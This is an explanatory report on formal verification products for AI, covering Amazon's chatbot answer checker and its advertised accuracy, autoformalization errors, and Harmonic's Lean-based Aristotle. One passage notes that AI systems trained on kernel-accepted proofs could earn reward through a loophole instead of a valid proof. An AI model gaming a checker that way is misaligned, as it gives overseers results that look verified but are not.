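# Companies selling formal verification and verified reasoning for AI

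## What does a machine-checked guarantee consist of, and who sells one for AI?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property in every case the model covers. In the 1960s computer scientists wrote such proofs by hand. This worked for small programs, but Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in *Model Checking* (2009) that a short program might need a long proof and that the method did not scale to large programs. Automation made it practical to verify larger systems, especially in chip design.

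Companies now also sell formal verification as a remedy for unreliable AI. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text, code and mathematics that read well but may be wrong. Amazon offers a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. The startups Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc use software to check every step of the mathematics they produce, and they increasingly apply the same technique to code. Imandra and several older firms verify trading systems, software and chips.

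In each case, the buyer gets a proof that a mathematical description of the system satisfies one precise statement. The proof does not show that the statement is the right one or that the description matches the real system.

### From a refund rule to a running system

Suppose an airline wants its website to follow the rule "refund if the delay is at least 5 hours". Building a website that can be trusted to follow it takes five steps: intent, specification, formal model, proof and running system.

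The intent is what the airline's managers want to happen. Their sentence leaves open whether the delay is measured from the scheduled departure or the scheduled arrival, and whether a cancelled flight counts. Only the managers can settle these questions, not software.

A specification is the exact statement, in a formal language, that somebody wants to prove. An engineer writes it, or a language model drafts it for an engineer to review. Here it might read: for every delay of d minutes, if d ≥ 300, then refund(d) is true. A program that refunds every passenger, late or not, satisfies this statement, because it doesn't cover delays under 300 minutes. If the managers meant "if and only if", the specification needs a second line. Software can check whether a list of requirements contradicts itself. Checking whether the list is complete is harder, and Clarke and colleagues found no consensus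 on what completeness would mean.

The formal model is the mathematical description of the refund program, and the proof is about this description. Tools can often derive the model from the source code; otherwise an engineer writes it by hand. The model may leave out something that matters. Suppose it treats the delay as a whole number of any size, while the real program counts seconds in a signed 16-bit number, which cannot go above 32,767. A ten-hour delay is 36,000 seconds, so the stored value wraps round to −29,536 and the passenger gets nothing. The proof is still correct for the model, but it does not apply to the program the airline runs.

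The size of this gap depends on the field. Circuits translate fairly directly into logic, which Clarke and colleagues think probably explains the early success of automatic verification in hardware. For software, somebody must first define what every construct in the programming language means. In 2009, Clarke and colleagues knew of no way to model hardware and software together as faithfully as either one alone.

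The proof shows that the model meets the specification. Software usually searches for the proof, with varying help from people or a language model. Suppose the programmer wrote "more than 300 minutes" where the rule needs "at least 300 minutes". Tests at 60, 200, 400 and 500 minutes all pass. The program is wrong only at exactly 300, so a tester who doesn't think of that value will miss the fault. No proof exists for the faulty version, and a good tool reports d = 300 as a counterexample, a specific case where the claimed property fails. For the corrected version, one line of reasoning covers every delay, because the specification assumes d ≥ 300 and the program returns true whenever d ≥ 300. This step can still fail because of a bug in the proving software, an unnoticed assumption, or a search that runs out of time.

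Testing samples cases. A tester could try every value of one small input, but adding a ticket price, a fare class and a timestamp soon creates more combinations than a computer could try. A proof covers all cases of the model at once by treating d as a symbol, as school algebra does. But tests have the advantage of running the real program on the real machine. A single test at 600 minutes would have exposed the 16-bit counter, which no proof about the simplified model could have done.

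Passengers deal with the running system, which engineers build and operate. It depends on a compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions), an operating system, a processor and a data feed that reports when aircraft land. If the feed reports a 300-minute delay as 299 minutes, even flawless code will deny a refund that the airline owes. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold for the running system, including the proof checker and every assumption in the model. A vendor can shrink the trusted base, for instance by using a verified compiler, but can't eliminate it.

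### Solvers, model checkers and proof assistants

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that checks whether a user's list of logical formulas about numbers, truth values and similar data can all be true at once. According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025), the solver returns "sat" if some values satisfy every formula, "unsat" if no values do, or "unknown". When it returns "sat", it can also supply values that satisfy the formulas.

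The user proves a claim with such a tool by entering the assumptions together with the opposite of the claim. For the faulty refund program, the conditions are "d is at least 300" and "d is not more than 300", which is the program's reason to refuse. The solver returns sat, with d = 300. For the corrected program, the second condition becomes "d is not at least 300". The two conditions cannot both hold, so the solver returns unsat, which proves the claim. Solvers can also handle fixed-width machine numbers, so an engineer who had included the 16-bit counter in the model could have found the ten-hour fault in the same way. "Unknown" means that the solver's methods could not settle the problem, or that it ran out of time or memory. Formulas that contain "for all" or "there exists" often cause this result.

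Model checking suits questions about sequences of events. It automatically explores all states a system can reach, or all states it can reach within a set number of steps. The airline might want to know that no passenger receives the same refund twice. An engineer describes the payment system as a set of states with transitions between them and writes the property in a temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The tool returns either a confirmation or a trace that leads to the failure. In one such trace, a claim arrives and the payment goes out, but the bank's confirmation gets lost, so the system retries and sends a second payment. Clarke and colleagues report that some engineers use model checkers only for these traces.

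The main obstacle is the number of states. Ten components with ten states each can combine in ten billion ways. Engineers therefore simplify the model or limit the search to a fixed number of steps. A limited search gives a weaker result, because finding no fault in 20 steps doesn't rule out one at step 21 unless someone also shows that any fault would have to appear within the first 20. Such a bound exists in principle for many properties, but it is often hard to compute.

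A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write definitions and proofs, and it checks every step. Lean is the most important one for the AI companies. It can handle statements far beyond the reach of automatic search, such as theorems about infinite families of objects, but a person or program has to supply the proof. Lean either accepts the proof or returns an error and a list of what remains to prove.

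The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean's kernel is a couple of thousand lines long, according to the course notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The surrounding software, including any AI, has to give the kernel a fully spelled-out proof, which the kernel rechecks from the start. An ordinary bug in that software can therefore waste time, but it should not cause the kernel to accept a false theorem.

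When Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a careful reader also has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals any such gap. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes stricter checks. The strictest uses comparator, a tool that builds the proof in isolation and compares the resulting theorem with a statement that a trusted person wrote beforehand. The reader still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator and its isolation, and the wording of that statement.

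The kernel's code is on that list because it can contain bugs. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the developers fixed a flaw in July 2026 that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones, even under comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this flaw, although it had had a different one.

### Why an unreliable model can work with a reliable checker

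Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it without having to trust the producer. If a language model proposes a hundred proofs and only one is valid, the kernel will accept that one and reject the rest. The model's error rate therefore affects how many attempts it takes to find a proof, but not whether an accepted proof is correct.

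Developers also train AI systems by rewarding them when the kernel accepts their proofs, and a system could earn that reward through a loophole instead of a valid proof. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside deliberate attempts to mislead. That seems a sensible default, so a buyer of AI-written proofs should expect more than the editor's ordinary check mark.

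None of this ensures that the formal statement matches the intended meaning. Someone has to translate "refund if the delay is at least 5 hours" into a formula, and companies increasingly leave that to a language model too. Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language, informal mathematics or source code into a formal language by an AI model. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a criterion for what counts as the same meaning, and distinguishes that criterion from the tests a computer can run, which only approximate it.

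A formal statement is faithful if it means what the person who asked for it intended. The kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the statement, not that the statement is faithful.

The course notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example of an unfaithful translation. The intended claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the formal version states that any prime equal to 4 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean accepts the proof even though it contains no information about primes. A literal translation can also be wrong. "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" is a standard theorem, but *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that a formal version is false unless it requires the set to be non-empty. Mathematicians assume this condition without thinking, so a faithful version has to add it to the original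 sentence.

*FaithformBench* (2026) sorts such failures into types that also apply to the airline's chatbot. In error induction, a true statement becomes a false one. For example, the chatbot correctly promises a refund for a six-hour delay, the translator writes down three hours, and the check rejects a good answer. In silent correction, a false statement becomes a true one. The chatbot wrongly promises a refund for a four-hour delay, the translator writes down five, and the solver approves the corrected claim, but the passenger reads the original. Semantic drift is any other mismatch in meaning. Silent correction looks the worst for anyone selling guarantees, because the check approves a false answer. Error induction tends to be noticed, since a false formal statement has no proof and a search may find a counterexample.

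Compilation, the routine test that a file is well formed, catches little of this. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes Lean files that compile although they are empty, define a mathematical concept as "True", or state only half of the theorem. Comparing the output with a single reference answer is not enough either, because one statement may have several faithful encodings, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes.

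People who verify software have long known that a specification error can do as much harm as a programming error, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). Its example is seL4, a verified operating-system core, whose developers had to revise the formal specification many times before it matched the behavior they wanted. AI produces more specifications faster, and it removes the engineer who used to notice problems while writing them by hand.

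In Amazon's product, language models translate the chatbot's answer and an SMT solver checks the translation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* makes the same distinction, warning that the translation may contain errors and describing the solver's step as sound if the translation is correct.

Developers can partly address this problem by translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original, searching for counterexamples, or having a person read the statement, which is often much shorter than its proof. For headline results in mathematics, *ProofVMM* (2026) reports criteria compiled by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, including a match with a trusted canonical statement and a check by an independent kernel. A famous theorem has a canonical statement that many experts have read, but an airline's refund policy and most software do not. Mathematics is therefore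 a favorable setting for this kind of guarantee, and success there does not automatically transfer to a help desk.

### What the products prove

The importance of each of the five steps varies by product. A theorem in pure mathematics involves no running system, so the only risks are errors in the statement or the checker. A verified chip design still has to be manufactured correctly, and a verified trading model is of little use if the exchange's live code differs from it. In most of these products, the proof is about something an AI produced or a conventional system that an AI may have helped write. Only the tools for neural networks, the trained mathematical functions that underlie modern AI, prove properties of the AI itself, and those properties are narrow, such as whether small changes to an image can alter its classification.

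| Kind of product | Example firms | Object of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checking | Amazon | Claims translated from a chatbot's answer, checked against rules extracted from a written policy |
| Mathematics | Harmonic, Math Inc | A theorem stated in Lean |
| Trading systems | Imandra | A formal model of how a trading venue handles orders |
| Software | AdaCore, TrustInSoft | Source code, for stated properties such as the absence of certain run-time errors |
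| Chips | Cadence, Synopsys | A circuit design before manufacture |
| Neural networks | MathWorks, Numalis | A trained network's outputs over a stated range of inputs |

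## How does Amazon check a chatbot's answer, and what does its 99% measure?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells an answer checker called Automated Reasoning checks. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards that customers can attach to a chatbot. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how Amazon built the checker and compare it with rival methods in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They also report the raw counts, so readers can work out what a figure like 99% means.

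### From a policy document to rules

The customer first uploads a policy, such as an airline's refund rules. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. For example, one rule from a park's admission policy is `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`, which means the low-season fee is 75% of the base fee. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. Software then merges the rules from all passages into a single policy model, M, treating variables with similar meanings as one.

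Each variable also has a plain-English description, which language models use later to translate answers. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* gives the example of a variable for full-time work whose description says only that it means working more than 20 hours a week. With that description, the checker might not recognize the phrase "full-time".

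A fault in the policy model affects every later check, so Amazon gives customers several ways to look for faults. Automatic checks flag contradictory rules and unused variables. Fixed templates turn the rules into English for staff to read, so no language model can misstate them. Staff can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect. A solver can generate scenarios that the rules permit, and staff then decide whether each one should be possible. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also describes a "fidelity report" that scores how well the rules match the source document. Customers can skip this vetting, which is a lot of work for a long document. An and colleagues ran 274 pages through the system and got 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

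### From an answer to a verdict

When the chatbot replies, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that the park allows entry. An SMT solver compares the translations by their logical meaning, so two formulas written differently can match. The confidence score for a pair of P and C is the share of translations that imply "if P, then C" without making P impossible. By default, all three must do so.

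The solver tests translations that pass this threshold against the policy model. In the conditions below, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means that the right side holds whenever the left side does.

| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence below the threshold | The language models read the text differently |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises contradict the policy |
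| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The policy rules out the conclusion |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The conclusion follows from the policy and the premises |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M ∧ P | The answer depends on something it leaves out |

The checker can also report that a text is too complex or that it found nothing it could translate.

The checker has to test for Impossible first, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Without this test, it could approve any answer to a question with an impossible premise.

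### The visitor with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the process with the example of a senior who wants to visit the park in the low season on a budget of $35.40. The chatbot answers that this is not enough. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the final admission fee with credits, which they buy in multiples of five at $0.60 per dollar of credit. Visitors who use credits can get a discount of at most 25%. They also pay a 10% tax on what they spend.

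| Step | Without credits | With $15 of credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| Spending after tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but can get in with them. The checker returns Satisfiable with both scenarios. Two 2025 language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, labeled the chatbot's answer valid, both based on the assumption that the smaller discount made credits a bad deal.

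Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong, because the visitor has a way to get in. The checker returns Satisfiable because the policy model represents the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, although the visitor chooses it. The rule language has no "for all" or "there exists", so it cannot directly express "there is some number of credits that would be enough". The difference is harmless here because neither verdict approves the answer.

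### What the counts add up to

For the main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents with human-annotated answers. They made some answers wrong by deleting a condition, reversing a yes or no, or merging contradictory conditions. This produced 563 items, of which 377 were correct answers and 186 were answers the checker should not approve. Because language models vary from run to run, they tested each item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had vetted.

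In the strictest setting, where all three translations must agree, the checker made 169 right approvals and 10 wrong ones. It also made 548 right rejections and 962 wrong ones, counting every finding other than Valid as a rejection. Four measures follow from these counts:

- Soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- Precision, the share of approvals that are right: 169/(169 + 10) = 94.4%
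- Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker approves: 169/(169 + 962) = 14.9%
- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right: (169 + 548)/1,689 = 42.4%

Soundness in this sense differs from soundness in logic, where it means never proving a falsehood. A checker that approves nothing makes no wrong approvals, so it would score 1 − 0/1,689 = 100%, higher than Amazon's score. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and therefore also report recall.

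Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A checker that approves every answer has a soundness equal to the share of correct answers, which is 67% in this test. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, the same checker would have 99% soundness.

A customer who sees "Valid" probably cares more about precision, the share of approved answers that are correct. In this test, about one approval in 18 was wrong. That share should be lower in practice, because a third of the test answers were wrong by design. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and the checker's error rates stayed the same, about one approval in 160 would be wrong.

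Comparison with other methods, including an "LLM judge" and LINC, clarifies the trade-off. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the policy and the answer and gives a verdict directly. LINC, an earlier research system, uses one model to translate text into logic several times and takes a vote on the prover's verdicts.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
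|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three matching translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% |
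| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% |

Amazon's strictest setting makes 20 fewer wrong approvals than the three unanimous judges, but also 197 fewer correct ones, and its precision is only two percentage points higher. With a single translation, Amazon's checker performs much like the judges, so the rise in soundness above 99% comes from comparing several translations. Even when only two of the three translations have to match, soundness is 99.2%, with a recall of 16.9%. The single judge with extended thinking approves more than three times as many correct answers as Amazon's strictest setting, with nearly the same precision as the unanimous judges. That judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Newer models might improve both the judges and Amazon's translations, so these gaps may have changed.

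LINC made only one wrong approval, the best soundness of any method that An and colleagues tested, so a customer choosing by soundness alone would pick it over Amazon's product. But LINC failed to translate the text in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

### Amazon's case for a cautious checker

An and colleagues consider low recall an acceptable tradeoff for soundness. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of interactions a day, and wanted to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. Soundness measures that likelihood. In a regulated business, wrongly telling a borrower that they qualify for 0% interest does more harm than a delay. Unapproved answers can go to staff, or back to the language model with the solver's feedback.

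An and colleagues tested this feedback on vetted policies from six businesses. When a language model used it to revise rejected answers, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the solver's two scenarios point to the missing condition. The model could rarely fix answers that the translators had interpreted differently. More than half of all answers still lacked approval after three rounds, so a business that relied on the checker would need many staff to handle them or customers willing to go without an approved answer.

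The gain was smaller on the ConditionalQA items, where the share of Valid answers rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. Both experiments used the checker itself to determine which answers had become Valid, so these figures measure how many more answers would pass, not how many of them are right. Each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Some human evidence on this comes from 14 questions that annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source document. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's checker approved an answer to one of them, while an ensemble of three LLM judges approved answers to nine.

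Vetting the policy model also raises recall. An and colleagues tested this in a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, the source of the five-hour delay rule. After a person corrected the unvetted policy model, recall rose from 25% to 45.5% (from 11 to 20 of the 44 correct answers), and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The corrections took several person-hours.

One of the faults concerned passengers whom the airline had denied boarding. The document first states that a passenger who didn't travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The language model had turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions, so a question about a passenger who was denied boarding triggered two conflicting rules, and the checker returned Impossible. The reviewer used this result to find the fault. Other problems were in the document itself, which doesn't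 make clear whether a passenger who takes the delayed flight can still claim a refund.

The case study is encouraging but small. The reviewer had already run about two-thirds of the tests while making corrections, so only a third were previously unused tests of the finished policy model. The tests included just 18 answers that the checker should have rejected. It wrongly approved none of them, but that result is statistically compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of up to about 15%.

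An and colleagues state several other limits. Tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and time limits are hard to translate without human help. Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. The wrong answers in the main test came from mechanical edits, which may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make on their own. The edited dataset isn't public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

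Amazon's documentation warns that a Valid finding covers only what the policy's variables can express, a limit that the test scores don't capture. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The checker might approve the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* also tells developers to look for parts of an answer that the system could not translate and therefore did not verify. However, the sample code on the same page returns "valid" as the overall result when given one Valid finding and one report of untranslatable text.

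The checker doesn't block anything itself, so the customer's software has to handle each finding. Through some of Amazon's interfaces, if a developer forgets to tag the text, the check doesn't run and the developer gets a normal response with no error message.

### The advertised "up to 99%"

Amazon previewed the product in December 2024. AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, but gave no percentage. The 99% figure appeared at the full launch in August 2025, when *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". The launch blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), called it "verification accuracy". Amazon was still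 using the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

None of these three announcements defines the figure or identifies the test it came from. Read literally, accuracy at detecting correct responses sounds like recall, which was 14.9% in the strictest setting of Amazon's published test. It could also mean overall accuracy, which was 42.4%. Of the four measures above, only soundness exceeds 99%.

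Soundness is therefore the most likely basis for the claim, though this is an inference. The paper's first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), also reported soundness above 99%, but it came out three months after the advertisement. Amazon may have based the claim on another internal test. The published results do not support the natural reading of the claim, which is that the checker recognizes 99% of correct answers or that 99% of its approvals are right.

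The Sydney announcement also contrasts "mathematical guarantees" with "probabilistic testing". The guarantees cover only the solver's deduction of C from M and P. Amazon has to test the translation from English to estimate how often it fails.

### Choosing a translation by logical strength

Requiring three matching translations catches many errors, but three models can misread the text the same way, and the solver's verdict may not reveal it. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a paper with several Amazon co-authors, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues show a case where reversing a "greater than" sign leaves the verdict unchanged. They trained a language model to detect such errors by comparing the English with the formula. Given a faithful translation and an unfaithful one, it scores the faithful one higher about 96% of the time, compared with about 86% for voting among five samples. The solver's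 verdict alone does no better than chance.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) take a different approach, developed at AWS, and apply it to cloud security. AWS has thousands of safety rules in English and wants software to check customers' configurations against them. A formula that is stricter than the English rule rejects some harmless configurations, while one that is weaker lets dangerous ones through. Acar and Goldweber therefore look for a sufficient formula, meaning that every configuration that satisfies it also satisfies the English rule.

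One rule requires logging for all "methods", the types of request that a web service accepts. A language model produced ten formal versions, and a solver sorted them into four groups of equivalent formulas. The four formulas in the largest group require logging for any methods that exist. Three others require that at least one method exists and that all methods have logging. A majority vote would choose the laxer version. The solver can show that the two versions differ only for a service with no configured methods, which passes the laxer one and fails the stricter one. AWS treats that configuration as a violation, so only the stricter version is safe.

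An entailment graph organizes these comparisons. Each node is a group of equivalent formulas, and an arrow runs from u to v if u implies v, which makes u the stronger formula. The search starts with the strongest formulas. At each arrow, the solver computes the extra cases that v would allow, v ∧ ¬u, and a language model judges whether all of them satisfy the English rule. The search moves to v if the model judges that they do, and otherwise doesn't follow that arrow.

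A mistaken "no" makes the formula stricter than necessary, but a mistaken "yes" can allow a violation. Acar and Goldweber give a Lean-checked proof that the chosen formula is sufficient as long as the language model never gives a mistaken "yes". A similar search in the opposite direction finds the strongest formulas that the English rule implies. If the two searches end at different formulas, the difference is what the English leaves open, and a person can then answer that specific question.

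The theorem doesn't show that a real language model meets its condition, so Acar and Goldweber tested one. They began with 64 rules, but for 44 of them all the candidate formulas were equivalent, so there was nothing to choose. For the other 20, an expert judged the choices after deploying compliant and non-compliant configurations on AWS. The graph method chose a safe formula in all 20 cases. Majority voting chose an unsafe formula in five cases, and a language model asked to pick the most consistent candidate did so in two. When the same model was asked about each formula separately, without the graph, it chose an unsafe formula in five cases and rejected every candidate in six others. The graph therefore seems to improve the choices, at least with this model.

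A larger test on 152 further statements did reveal failures. A language model flagged 13 of the graph method's choices, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three, the model had output an incorrect "yes", and the chosen formula was unsafe. In the other ten, none of the candidates was sufficient, but the software returned a formula anyway because it treats the strongest candidates as sufficient without checking them.

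Acar and Goldweber count these ten cases as abstentions and call the method safe on "at least" 149 of the 152 statements. But nobody inspected the choices that the model didn't flag, so 149 is the most that could have been safe. Counting the ten as failures lowers the maximum to 139, or 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions and flagged the suspicious choices, so it could have missed its own misreadings.

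### Checking actions instead of answers

Amazon also uses formal rules to limit AI agents, in which a language model operates tools such as a payment system. AWS announced the product in March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Customers write policies in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, and attach them to a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway blocks every action unless a policy permits it. For example, a retailer could permit refunds under $500 and forbid any refund more than 90 days after the order.

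Checking a request to a tool is easier than checking an answer because the request arrives as structured data, with the refund amount in its own field, so no language model has to interpret it before the gateway applies the rule. A language model can still make translation errors earlier, when it converts a customer's English description of a policy to Cedar. An analysis tool then turns the policies into formulas and looks for logical faults, such as a rule that requires someone to have gold and platinum status at once. It can also show the customer whether an edited policy permits more than the old one did.

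The analysis cannot determine whether $500 was the limit the retailer intended. The gateway checks only whether an action is allowed, and some of the values it checks come from the language model. If a customer is owed $40 and the agent requests a refund of $400, the gateway lets the request through because it complies with the policy.

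## How does Harmonic's Aristotle prove mathematics, and what has it proved?

Harmonic, a California startup, makes an AI system called Aristotle that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle's users can write the formal statement themselves, whereas Amazon's checker always relies on language models to translate the answer.

Harmonic calls its goal "mathematical superintelligence". When it raised money in 2025, it predicted that Aristotle would help solve significant open problems in mathematics, physics and computer science, but it did not define a test for mathematical superintelligence. It also advertises that Aristotle eliminates hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce.

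### From a theorem to a checked proof

Aristotle starts with a theorem stated in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof belongs. As Achim, Best and colleagues explain in Harmonic's technical paper, *Aristotle* (2025), a language model first writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It then breaks the proof into lemmas, which are smaller results with short proofs, and translates each lemma's statement into Lean. If Lean rejects a translation as malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again.

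The informal proof often has gaps, and the system translates some lemmas into Lean incorrectly. These errors waste time but don't make the result wrong. A lemma can support the final proof only if the system proves it, and Lean checks that the target theorem follows from the proved lemmas. A mistranslated lemma is a different lemma that may be useless, so only the target theorem has to be stated accurately.

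A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem. At each point, Lean lists the remaining goals, and a language model proposes next steps, called tactics. One tactic might split a claim about whole numbers into an even case and an odd case. One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but the system must prove every case that tactic creates. The search therefore picks the most promising tactic and works first on the case that looks hardest, so that it finds dead ends early.

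The search can also show that a goal is false by proving its negation. This helped Harmonic find four false exercises in a Lean version of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. One was the claim that a function f has derivative L at x₀ exactly when, for every ε > 0, all x close enough to x₀ satisfy |f(x) − f(x₀) − L(x − x₀)| < ε|x − x₀|. The inequality fails at x = x₀, where both sides are 0, so the "<" should be "≤".

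If an attempt to prove the theorem fails, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and returns the list to the language model. The model keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones to break the argument into smaller steps or to try another strategy.

Formalizing an argument can also repair it. In one draft, the language model generated an argument that a sequence of positive integers was strictly decreasing and so must eventually become constant, but a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant. The draft mixed several meanings of "decreasing", and Aristotle fixed the error while turning the idea into a Lean proof.

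Harmonic also uses checked proofs to train its model. It started with a pretrained language model and a large collection of mathematical statements, many of which software had translated into Lean. The search tries to prove these statements, and the model trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, except the trivial ones. The model also trains on goals that the search proved, disproved or failed to settle, to learn to estimate which goals are worth pursuing. On very hard problems, Harmonic repeats this cycle during the attempt, retraining the model on its work so far.

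Aristotle sends plane geometry problems to a separate solver outside Lean. Its core, a program called Yuclid, applies geometric rules to known facts and combines the resulting equations. For example, AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC², which is a linear equation in the squared lengths. Lean's kernel doesn't check the solver's results, so trusting them means trusting the solver's code.

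### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, full marks on five problems was enough for a gold medal, and Aristotle solved five. Achim and colleagues call all five solutions formal, but only four are Lean proofs. Harmonic's public code contains these four, for problems 1, 3, 4 and 5. The fifth solution was to problem 2, the geometry problem.

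Harmonic's staff translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Achim and colleagues say that people formalized nothing else. When a problem asked for an unknown value, such as the smallest constant that makes an inequality true, a language model first proposed candidate answers. The search used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, and Harmonic ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel. The paper does not give the running time or the cost.

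Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the same score with solutions in ordinary language.

| | Harmonic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Input | Statements that staff translated by hand | Official problem texts | Problem texts in ordinary language |
| Solutions | Four Lean proofs and one from the geometry solver | Prose | Prose |
| Time | Not reported | Contest limit | Contest limit |
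| Check | Software | IMO coordinators | Human judges, outside the official process |

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's 2024 systems needed experts to translate problems into formal languages, and two to three days of computing. A year later, Google's model worked from the official problem texts within the time limit. OpenAI did not enter the competition, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that its model followed the contestants' rules, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or other tools. The IMO had contacted OpenAI about a formal version of the contest. The company declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language, according to a post by OpenAI's Noam Brown that Willison quotes.

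Lean was therefore not necessary for a gold-level score, but it made the proofs easier to check. Achim and colleagues argue that verifying a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard for a person as writing one. Google needed expert graders to read every line, whereas a reader of Harmonic's Lean proofs can concentrate on four short statements. But Google's graders checked the solutions against the original questions, while Lean checked Harmonic's proofs only against Harmonic's own translations of the questions.

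In its July 2025 launch announcement, Harmonic placed Aristotle "among the first" to reach formally verified gold level. It later described Aristotle, less cautiously, as "the first model" to produce formally verified solutions to five of the problems. ByteDance also announced a formal result at gold level with its own system, Seed-Prover.

The contest no longer distinguishes between the leading systems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four AI models and all four scored 42 out of 42.

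### Erdős problem 124

Contest problems have known solutions, so Harmonic's users turned to open ones. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began listing them on a website in 2023 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on problem 124, and within hours it produced a proof in Lean. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev posted that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute".

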